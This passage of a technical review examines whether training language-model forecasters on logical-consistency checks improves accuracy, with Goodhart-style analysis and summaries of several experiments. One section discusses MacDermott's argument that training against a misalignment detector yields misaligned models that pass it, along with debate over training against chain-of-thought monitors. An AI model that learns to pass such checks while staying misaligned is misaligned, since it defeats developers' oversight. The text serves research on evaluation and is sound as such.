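Under Goodhart's law, training on a proxy can still help at first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied when the gains turn into losses. They used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could compute the true reward exactly. For each environment they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true one. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell, even though the agents had no intention of passing a test.

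The explanation is geometric. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a region with flat walls, and each reward is a direction in that region. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. But when the optimiser reaches a wall, it has to move along it, and that new direction may reduce the true reward.

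As an invented example, let x be how much a forecaster's forecasts commit to, y its consistency, and x + y its accuracy. Suppose the model's limits require y ≤ 1 − x/2. Training on y alone from (0, 0) first moves the forecaster to (0, 1), raising its accuracy from 0 to 1. After that, it can become more consistent only by committing to less. At (−1, 1.5), its consistency has risen to 1.5, but its accuracy has fallen to 0.5.

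Karwowski and colleagues also prove a rule for stopping in time. If θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the developer should stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is 45° and the proxy's vector has length 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. The first stretch gains 1 per unit and the slide along the wall gains about 0.45, so the rule stops training at (0, 1).

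In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. Using it for consistency training would also require a bound on the angle between consistency and correctness, and estimating that bound takes at least some questions with known answers.

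### What a pass is worth as evidence

The geometry concerns how good the trained model is. A separate matter is what an observer can learn from seeing it pass. Call a model right if its answers on some topic are accurate enough for the intended use, and wrong otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

odds(right, given a pass) = odds(right) × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For a relation that nobody trained on, its size depends on the relation and the models. Training on the relation raises the denominator, because it teaches wrong models to pass. The table assumes that 10% of models are right beforehand and that a right model passes 90% of the time.

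| Chance that a wrong model passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 9% |

Most of the loss comes early. By the time wrong models pass 30% of the time, the chance that a passing model is right has already halved. In the last row, a pass makes the model slightly less likely to be right. That can happen if well-informed forecasters give answers that vary by a few points between runs and so sometimes fail, while a forecaster with one fixed answer never fails. If training makes right and wrong models alike pass 100% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a model is right.

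A failure still proves an error, however the developer trained the model.

### Discarding failures or training them away

Matt MacDermott gave a well-known version of this argument in 2025 about misalignment detectors, which are tests for whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Suppose a laboratory has a list of training methods, and a method picked at random produces an aligned model, one with the intended goals, 10% of the time. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. If the laboratory discards each model that fails and picks another method at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This takes between five and six training runs on average, since 18% of models pass.

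Now suppose the training objective includes a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its parameters, to a misaligned model that passes, so training can make it pass with a small change that leaves it misaligned. All the models then pass and about 10% are aligned, the same share as without a test. The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but he presents the 10% only as the likely answer, because nobody can say exactly how a penalty changes the path that training takes.

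He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who each test candidates by having them translate one sentence. Alice asks passers-by until one of them can do it, and that person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so anyone can look up the translation before claiming the prize.

The chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 50% however many models are drawn, because the test doesn't affect how the candidates are produced. The tenth model has the same 10% chance of being aligned as the first, and the same chances of passing, so the first model to pass is a random pick from all the models that would pass. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this selection without intervention, and the 50% already allows for the test's errors.

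This guarantee no longer holds when the score guides the search. Suppose the laboratory adjusts each of the 820 failing models to try to make it pass, and succeeds with half of them without changing whether any is aligned. Then 405 misaligned and 5 aligned models join those that passed on their own. Of the 590 models that now pass, 95 are aligned, or 16%. Choosing the highest scorer among thousands of models, instead of the first to reach a fixed threshold, also changes the odds, since the top scores may come from an unusual group. MacDermott concedes that ordinary validation, where developers test a model on data kept out of training, lies somewhere in between. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so even a held-out test becomes less informative with repeated use.

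The argument carries over to consistency, but the numbers don't, because the 10% and 90% are invented and correctness comes in degrees and varies by topic. The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, since ten models trained on the same documents will share many misconceptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's methods never produce a right model and a 50% chance that they produce one 20% of the time. The average is still 10%. If the developer redraws until a model passes, that model is certainly wrong in the first case and has a 69% chance of being right in the second, so its overall chance of being right is 35% instead of 50%. A long run of failures is also a reason to suspect the methods.

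In MacDermott's example, training on the test never makes a misaligned model aligned. Consistency training has an advantage here, because removing a contradiction sometimes corrects a wrong answer. It may therefore change the share of models that are right as well as the share that pass.

### When training on the check is the better choice

A published reply to MacDermott builds on this possibility, arguing that training and validation measures differ in degree, since almost everything in a training objective is some sort of proxy for what developers want. Training on a proxy lowers the likelihood ratio but may raise the prior odds by more, in which case the product of the two, which is what matters, rises.

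With MacDermott's numbers, keeping the test out of training and discarding the models that fail it raises the odds that a model is aligned ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. If training on the test makes every model pass, it has to produce aligned models more than half the time to do better. The threshold is lower for a weaker test. If aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the share of aligned models from 10% to just 18%, and training on the test does better if it raises the share above that.

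Cost also matters, because a developer who can afford only one training run can't discard a failure and try again. In the original example, that run has an 82% chance of failing, which would leave the developer with a model that is probably bad and no money to train another.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post that discusses MacDermott's argument among others, takes a middle position (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It argues that proxies are much more useful for evaluation if developers keep them out of training, but that some probably belong in training anyway. Developers then have to decide which proxies to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

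This seems right as far as it goes, and the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both sides accept that training on a proxy tends to make it a worse measure. The reply is about which procedure yields the better model. But to compare the procedures, a developer needs to know what share of the models produced by training are right, and can't learn that from a check that every model passes. Suppose consistency training raised the share from 10% to 60%. The developer could expect a better model from training than from discarding failures, but would need known answers, or at least some relation kept out of training, to find that out.

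### How close are the wrong models that pass?

Much of the dispute depends on whether MacDermott is right to assume that wrong models that fail a check are close to wrong models that pass it. For consistency checks, whether this is true depends on which relation the check tests.

Passing the negation check means less after training on it, almost by construction, because the check only requires the probabilities of A and "not A" to sum to 100%. Suppose A is true, and a forecaster gives A 90% and "not A" 60%. Cutting the 60% to 10% leaves two good forecasts, while cutting the 90% to 40% leaves two poor ones. Both changes are 50 points, and both bring the violation score to zero. The trader's repair falls in between, at about 71% for A and 29% for "not A", which makes the forecast for A worse and the one for "not A" better. Paraphrase checks have the same weakness.

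Checks that tie many questions together are harder to pass by changing only a few answers. In the linearity test, for example, a function that returns a random bit for each string of 20 bits agrees with any linear function on only about half of the strings. Roughly half a million of its answers would have to change for it to pass every time, whether or not the resulting function was correct. But a large change in answers may require only a small change in a network's parameters. A network that has learned the parity of the wrong two bits passes perfectly, and training could produce it as easily as one that has learned the parity of the right two.

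Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to make the checks harder to pass for a model with little knowledge. A developer could draw a random sample of relations for each question, or train against an adversary that searches for instances the model will fail. Both methods should rule out some of the nearby wrong models that pass, but they cannot rule out one whose answers describe a coherent false world.

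Closeness isn't decisive on its own either, as the reply to MacDermott points out, because the rest of the training objective also affects the model. In the objective L(θ) + λ · E[φ], going from failing every instance to passing every instance adds exactly λ. If the change lowers L by more than that, training doesn't favor it, however small the step. And if L rewards right answers, changing a failing model into a right one may lower L less than changing it into one that merely passes.

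This is probably why consistency terms have long been accepted in machine learning. As Fluri and colleagues note, many training methods reward a model for giving the same output on altered versions of an input, typically where correct labels exist but are expensive. Training on the labels that developers can afford then penalizes wrong answers. Forecasts about 2040 have no labels, so L does the least there to keep a model away from wrong answers that pass the checks.

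## Pushing forecasters towards consistency on one relation

Only experiments can settle whether making a forecaster more consistent on one relation also makes it more consistent on the others, or more accurate. Paleka and colleagues ran a fairly direct experiment on language models from 2024. They first measured how closely consistency and accuracy are correlated when neither is being optimised. Then they built a forecaster that corrects its own violations of a chosen relation, and tested it on all ten relations.

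### Consistency and accuracy without any pressure

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a language model wrote from news articles. All the events happened in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so that data could not include the outcomes. They dropped every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and plotted 14 forecasters on the website questions and 12 on the news questions. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage violation score and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

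| Relation | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations look respectable. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. But the correlations for individual relations vary a great deal, and the one for negation is positive on one set and negative on the other.

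Some of this variation is probably noise. With 12 forecasters, a rough 95% interval around −0.36 runs from −0.77 to 0.27, so negation may have no real relationship with accuracy on the news questions, or a weak positive one. The interval should be wider, because it treats the forecasters as independent, but several are the same model with and without written reasoning.

The choice of violation score matters too. Paleka and colleagues also used a second score, which they call frequentist. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs, so that some error comes from the limited number of simulations. The score measures how large a violation is relative to that kind of error. For negation it is

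|F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √( F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A)) + 0.001 ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have a frequentist score of 0.14, just above the threshold of 0.13. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.30, which is about twice as bad, whereas their arbitrage score was more than five times as bad. With the frequentist score, the overall correlations rise to 0.85 on the website questions and 0.66 on the news questions. The correlation for expected evidence on the website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77, although the forecasts are the same.

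Conditional is the only relation whose correlation with accuracy is high on both sets and both scores, ranging from 0.69 to 0.92, though Double conditional is close behind. A developer who wanted a quick indicator of accuracy for untrained forecasters would do well to start with Conditional.

### A forecaster that repairs itself

ArbitrageForecaster is a program wrapped around an ordinary language model. To answer a question A, it does the following:

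1. It has a language model write the related questions that the chosen relation needs, such as "not A" for negation.
2. It asks the base model for a forecast on each question separately.
3. It computes the prices at which the trader in the betting scheme would stop, which satisfy the relation.
4. It returns the trader's price for A and discards the rest.

For negation and paraphrase, the trader's price is an average in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the base model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 50% chance of passing. Averaging 70% and 50% in log odds gives about 60%, which the program returns.

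The program can still give inconsistent answers, because it builds a new set of related questions for each question it receives. When asked whether the bill will fail to pass, it negates that question and may word the result differently from the original question. If the base model gives the new wording 75%, the program returns 37% for "not pass". The program's two answers then add up to 97%, which is much closer to 100% than the earlier 120%.

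Repeating the procedure narrows the gap. At depth two, the program uses its own depth-one answers as the base forecasts and repairs those, and each further depth repairs the answers from the depth before. With paraphrase, the depth-four answer averages the base model's log odds over five successive rewordings of the question, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers converge to values strictly between 0 and 1 as the depth increases, the violation score on the program's own related questions goes to zero.

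Repairing all ten relations would take 49 model calls per question at depth one, and each further level would multiply that number by 49. Even with the small model gpt-4o-mini, Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost per question at about 2 cents for depth one and $2,500 for depth four, so they tested only four versions: negation, paraphrase, negation followed by paraphrase, and expected evidence.

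The expected evidence version picks another question B, asks for the probabilities of B, of A given B, and of A given "not B", and repairs these three forecasts together with the one for A. It does this up to four times, with a new B each time. The running forecast for A gets more weight in each round (1, then 4, 7 and 10) so that the last B doesn't dominate.

### What happened to the other relations

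The next table shows the average arbitrage violation score on the news questions, first for gpt-4o-mini alone and then for each version at depth four (or after four rounds, for expected evidence). Bold marks the repaired relations.

| Relation | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | **0.004** | 0.024 | **0.003** | 0.025 |
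| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | **0.002** | **0.001** | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | **0.007** |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
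| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten together | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation cut the average negation violation by almost 90% and the share of failing pairs from 43% to 9%. But the violation score for "and" rose almost sixfold, with its share of failures rising from 20% to 65%, and the score for conditional more than doubled. Of the nine relations outside the repair, four improved and five got worse. The forecasts also became less accurate as early as depth one, where the Brier score was 0.204.

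Repairing paraphrase had much milder side effects. Only conditional got worse, and the Brier score improved to 0.175. Repairing expected evidence lowered the average violation on every relation and improved the Brier score to 0.173. But the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so the repair must have removed some large violations while pushing more pairs just over the threshold.

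Paleka and colleagues are more cautious than the last column might suggest. They see no reliable improvement in accuracy or on relations the repair didn't target, and write that natural ways of improving consistency "tend to overfit to specific consistency checks". This is fair for the four versions as a group. They tested a single small model and give no margins of error, so the difference between 0.185 and 0.173 may not mean much. They also warn that a model in training could exploit the consistency measure, based on this experiment, in which a forecaster became more consistent on a relation without becoming more accurate.

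A developer could not have used the correlations from before the repair to decide which version to choose. On the news questions, consistency on paraphrase and expected evidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.13 and −0.11), yet repairing them coincided with better forecasts. Consistency on negation did not track accuracy in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* either, where it declined while training on outcomes improved the forecasts.

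The relations outside the repair gave some sign of the lost accuracy. Negation scores alone would rank the two least accurate versions as the best, at 0.003 and 0.004. The score over all ten relations ranks the negation version last and the expected evidence version first, which is close to their order by accuracy. It is less useful for the version that repaired both negation and paraphrase, whose overall score (0.031) is nearly the same as the untouched model's (0.030) although its Brier score is 9% worse. Adding paraphrase to the repair removed most of the visible damage to the other relations but did not recover any accuracy.

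### Why the relations might differ

Paleka and colleagues predicted that the repair would work best on symmetric relations, and the results fit. The violation on the repaired relation fell by 89% for negation, 85% for paraphrase and 53% for expected evidence. Negating a question twice gives something very close to the original, so the program repairs nearly the same pair whichever question it starts from. Repeated paraphrasing can drift from the original. Expected evidence needs a second question, and the test uses different second questions from the repair.

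This explains how well each repair hits its own target, but not what happens elsewhere. The rest of this explanation is conjecture.

The five relations that got worse under negation repair are the five that include a conjunction: "A and B", "B but not A", or all three events together. The correct negation of "both will happen" is "at least one will not", but a model could easily answer as if it were "neither will". Suppose the model gives A 40%, B given A 50%, and "A and B" 20%, which satisfies conditional exactly. It should give the negation of "A and B" 80%, but it answers as if the negation were "neither will happen" and gives 40%. The repair then raises "A and B" from 20% to 38%. The forecasts now satisfy negation, but if the forecasts for A and for B given A don't change, the violation of conditional rises from 0 to 0.04, four times the threshold.

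A shift towards 50% could also contribute, because averaging two answers that disagree tends to produce a less extreme one. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails the "but", conditional and double conditional checks, and results on all three got worse. But it passes "and" and "and-or", where results also got worse, so the shift doesn't obviously explain the whole pattern.

Accuracy fell even though the trader's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the total score on A and "not A" together, and the program returns only its answer to A. If the model's direct answer to A was better than the one implied by its answer to "not A", mixing the two makes it worse. Treating the repair as a plain average gives a rough estimate of how poor the answers to the negated questions were. The Brier score at depth one could then be no worse than the average of the two scores that went into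 it. For that average to reach 0.204 when the direct answers scored 0.185, the negated answers would need to have scored at least 0.223, which is not far from the 0.25 that always saying 50% would score.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on a set of questions from 2026 and 0.176 on their negations. A forecaster that handled negation perfectly would have scored the same on both.

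The gains from paraphrase and expected evidence may have little to do with consistency. Both versions combine several forecasts of the same event, and averaging noisy forecasts usually helps whether or not a logical relation links them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests plain averaging by having GPT-5.1 answer each question ten times. Averaging the answers improved the Brier score by 6.6% over a single answer and cut the squared error on negation by 76%, without using any related questions. The expected evidence version improved the Brier score by 6.5%. The models and questions differ, so the close match is partly luck, but averaging alone can produce gains of this size.

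Paleka and colleagues also hoped that, with expected evidence, considering whether B will happen would bring new information to bear on A, but they found no clear evidence either way. They suggest comparing the program with a model that simply thinks about the same related questions before answering. Comparing it with the same number of repeated answers would also be useful.

### Two ways to reach perfect consistency

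A forecaster can satisfy the same relations perfectly in more than one way, with different effects on accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* shows this with 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. A language model wrote related questions for each one, making groups of about seven. The relations were negation, partitions (sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities add up to 1) and chains of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 first forecast every question separately. Several methods then adjusted those forecasts without changing the model's weights, and the table shows the results.

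| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in squared error on negation |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten answers to each question | −6.6% | −76% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the group consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Show GPT-5.1 the group with the reasoning behind each forecast | −5.8% | −22% |

The second and third methods both remove every violation, on partitions and chains as well as negation. One makes the forecasts somewhat more accurate and the other makes them less accurate, but a tester who saw only the perfect consistency scores could not have known which method had improved accuracy. The instructions for the third method even included a warning against making arbitrary adjustments just to force consistency.

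The nearest consistent forecasts are a compromise between the original two, chosen without regard to which was more accurate. For the candidate given a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, the nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong.

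To do better, the forecaster needs a reason to trust one answer over the other, which it can't get from the numbers alone. The last row of the table supports this. When GPT-5.1 could read the evidence behind all the related forecasts, its accuracy improved more than with the nearest consistent forecasts, but most of the violations remained. Comparing related questions may help mainly by bringing evidence together, with some consistency as a by-product.

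### Asking a model to be consistent

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues changed the instructions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which they describe as a simple proxy for training the models to be more consistent. They assumed that for any given measure of consistency, some method would improve it. They wanted to know whether improving one measure would improve or degrade the others.

For negation, they told the model to first write out the opposite question and then answer both together, so that it reasons about the same pair whichever question it receives. For paraphrase, they told it to rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that version, hoping that different wordings would lead to the same standard form.

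The tests covered three relations: negation on 175 pairs, paraphrase on 104 questions with three rewordings each, and Bayes' rule on 51 sets. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
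| GPT-4, negation | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

The negation instructions improved consistency on negation in both models, but both got worse on paraphrase. GPT-4 also got worse on Bayes' rule. ArbitrageForecaster showed a similar pattern, but the samples here are small. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 19 to 5 on negation, and rose from 13 to 18 on paraphrase and from 30 to 35 on Bayes' rule. The fall is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain either rise. Fluri and colleagues similarly call paraphrase slightly worse and Bayes' rule not significantly changed, and take this as a small bit of evidence that improving one relation need not improve consistency in general.

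The paraphrase instructions did not make either model more consistent across rewordings, apparently because the models did not arrive at the same standard form each time and because the instructions were confusing. ArbitrageForecaster avoids the first problem by averaging the answers to several rewordings, which doesn't require the model to recognise that two questions are the same.

GPT-3.5-turbo's results are a reason for caution about all the side effects. Under the paraphrase instructions, its rate of strong violations of Bayes' rule fell from 68.6% to 45.1%, even though its consistency on paraphrase got worse. New instructions can evidently change a model's answers on other relations without making it more consistent on the one they target. Some of the changes under the negation instructions may therefore come from the new wording rather than from consistency on negation. The experiment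 also couldn't measure any change in accuracy, because the questions were about events that hadn't happened yet.

### What fixed weights leave out

Neither experiment changed a model's weights. ArbitrageForecaster only recombines a model's answers, so the model cannot learn to recognise test questions or give evasive answers, but it also cannot learn from its mistakes. Training could therefore turn out either worse or better than ArbitrageForecaster.

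Paleka and colleagues left training to future work, but they suggest an approach modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that improved by training on the results of its own search. The developer would train the base model on ArbitrageForecaster's answers, apply ArbitrageForecaster to the trained model, and repeat. The negation results suggest a risk, because the first round would train gpt-4o-mini on forecasts that are more consistent on negation but less accurate than its own.

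Others have since begun to train models on consistency. Andrews mentions Kim and colleagues (2026), who made a model's beliefs more coherent by fine-tuning it on a self-consistency loss, and Lee and colleagues (2025), who proposed consistency-based rewards for training forecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also fine-tunes a model, with a penalty for violating the paper's three kinds of relation.

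## Fine-tuning on some relations and testing on others

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which ArbitrageForecaster never does, so it could teach a model something general about which answers are consistent with each other. It could also teach the model only the patterns in the training questions. Researchers can find out by testing the model on questions that differ increasingly from those it was trained on: new instances of a trained relation, the same relation in new words, and relations left out of training.

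### New words for the same relation

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems about people standing in a line. The model reads a shuffled list of statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and answers a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version of each problem reverses the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list again. This doesn't change the facts, so the model should give the same answer. Other problems have the same structure but use different word pairs, such as older and younger.

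Jiang and Zhai call each word pair a relation, but in the sense used here, all the problems test one relation, paraphrase, with different words. Training on "older" and testing on "in front of" is a much smaller change than training on negation and testing on conditional probabilities.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on problems that never used "in front of" or "behind". They trained three models on six other word pairs using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct answers. The second of these was trained on the two versions of each problem together, and the third added a consistency loss, a penalty for giving the two versions different answer probabilities. They trained a fourth model with reinforcement learning on 19 word pairs, none of them about position in a line. The table gives the results on "in front of" and "behind", where guessing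 would be right half the time. Agreement is the share of problems whose two versions get the same answer.

| Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Supervised, other word pairs | 56.4% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Supervised, versions together | 54.5% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Supervised, with consistency loss | 56.2% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
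| Reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |

All three supervised models scored 100% on the word pairs they had trained on. On "in front of" and "behind", they showed no clear improvement over the untrained model, given a margin of error of about 2.3 points on each agreement figure. Their training had included "left" and "right", which seems to be about the most similar pair possible.

A perfect score in training can also have a trivial cause. In an earlier version, each problem began with a list of names that happened to be in the right order. A model fine-tuned on them scored at least 99% on lines of up to 2,048 people, and its two answers agreed 99.9% of the time. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62% on the original versions and 66% on the rewritten ones, only slightly above the untrained model. Testing on new problems from the same generator would not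 have revealed the shortcut, because the model would have answered them consistently and correctly.

Reinforcement learning did transfer. Across twelve held-out word pairs, agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5% and accuracy from about 61% to 86%. Jiang and Zhai trained the model twice and reported the run with the higher agreement on these pairs. The other run reached 81.3%, so the choice made little difference across the twelve pairs. It made more difference on "in front of" and "behind", where the reported run reached 73.3% and the other 67.3%.

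The training problems had lines of 16 to 128 people, and the gains did not extend to longer lines. At 256, 512 and 1,024 people, agreement on "in front of" and "behind" was below chance. Chance depends on how often the model answers "yes". If it answers "yes" to a share q of the questions regardless of their content, its answers to the two versions match in q² + (1 − q)² of cases, which is 68% when q is 0.8. Agreement can fall below this level if the model tends to answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

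Invented words were difficult too. Jiang and Zhai wrote problems with "vorpward" and "morpward" and explained in the prompt that the two are opposites. On lines of up to 32 people, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 90.5% of the original versions, but only 60.0% of the versions in which some statements used the opposite word.

### Agreement on right answers and on wrong ones

The program that generates these problems also knows the answers, so Jiang and Zhai can divide the pairs into three groups. R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Then

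agreement = R + D, and average accuracy = R + U/2.

On "in front of" and "behind", GPT-5-mini got both the original and rewritten versions right in 54.6% of pairs (R), both wrong in 12.6% (D), and only one right in 32.9% (U). Its accuracy was still similar on the original versions (70%) and the rewritten ones (72%), because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled. Much of the inconsistency between versions may have nothing to do with the wording, since the model's answers matched only 75% of the time when it received the identical prompt twice, compared with 67% for the two versions.

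Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. In Qwen3-8B, an older and slightly smaller model, Jiang and Zhai switched off four attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text. Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original versions and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewritten ones.

| | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.5% | 52.0% |
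| Both wrong | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Exactly one right | 19.0% | 7.0% |

Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but the share of pairs with both answers right hardly changed, so the increase came from pairs with both answers wrong. The model already tended to say "yes", and the four heads had supplied about 40% of the signal that depended on the particular problem. Without them, the model defaulted to "yes" more often. A tester without an answer key would have seen only the rise in agreement.

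### Where the reinforcement learning gains came from

The reinforcement learning runs gave the model one point for a correct answer and a bonus for agreeing with the answers to other versions of the same problem more often than chance. Jiang and Zhai show in an appendix that the bonus had no effect, so the result should not be credited to rewarding correctness and consistency together.

The training method sampled four answers to each prompt and rescaled their rewards by the group's average and spread. Since every answer was "yes" or "no", all the right answers in a group got one reward and all the wrong ones got a lower one. The bonus could change the size of the gap between these two rewards, but rescaling cancelled the change. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and of 1.25, 0, 0, 0 become the same four numbers after rescaling, so the model in effect learned from correctness alone.

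Jiang and Zhai then changed the grouping so that the bonus could affect the training. Agreement was 1.8 points higher with the bonus in one pair of runs and 0.2 points higher in another. Changing only the random seed shifts agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus may have had no effect. When the sampled answers to a problem disagreed, the majority was almost always right, and rewarding agreement pushed the model in nearly the same direction as rewarding correctness. If the majority were usually wrong, the two rewards would push in opposite directions.

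Neither the consistency loss nor the agreement bonus produced a clear gain on held-out words. The gain came from rewarding known answers. A program can compute those answers for questions about people in a line, but nobody has them for a forecast about 2040.

The model may also have had less to learn than the size of the gain suggests. Only 28 of the 600 training steps changed the weights, because on the others all four answers to each prompt were the same. On short lines, the untrained model answered "yes" to 96% of the original versions about "in front of" and "behind". Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could separate the true cases from the false ones almost perfectly. After training, the signal about the particular problem was much stronger relative to the tendency to answer "yes". Jiang and Zhai don't claim to have found the full mechanism, but weakening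 a tendency that affects every word pair would explain why training on some pairs helped on others.

### Logical forms absent from training

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the logical form of the statements instead of the vocabulary. They trained models on 1,500 deduction problems whose rules all had the form "if A, then B". They then tested the models on the same kind of problem with the rules rewritten, for example as "not A, or B", with double negations, or by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "at least one is not". In a mixed set, each deduction step used a randomly chosen rewrite.

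The LoGIST system converts each problem into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no branches that depends on the problem's logic, not its wording. A separate network turns the diagram into a vector, which the language model receives along with the text. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B with and without this vector on the mixed set, after training on the same problems and their correct answers. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods. A changed answer is one that differs between a problem and its rewritten version.

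| Training | Changed answers, without → with LoGIST | Accuracy, without → with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

LoGIST improved accuracy by 1.3 to 5.5 points across two language models, three training methods and four sets of rewritten problems. With reinforcement learning, it had a much larger effect on consistency, roughly halving the share of answers that changed when a problem was rewritten. Both answers are therefore probably wrong in many of the pairs that newly agree.

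LoGIST is weak evidence that consistency spreads to new logical forms by itself. Equivalent problems have the same diagram, so the diagram in effect identifies them as equivalent. The models without the diagram are closer to ordinary fine-tuning, and they changed their answers on 19% to 37% of the mixed problems. How the model receives the diagram also matters. When Liu and colleagues wrote it out as text in the prompt, the supervised model changed its answers slightly more often than with no diagram (21.3% against 19.0%).

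### From new wording to a new relation

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) got further without using any correct answers. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then added a remark in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to respond as it had without the remark. The relation is that irrelevant text shouldn't change the answer.

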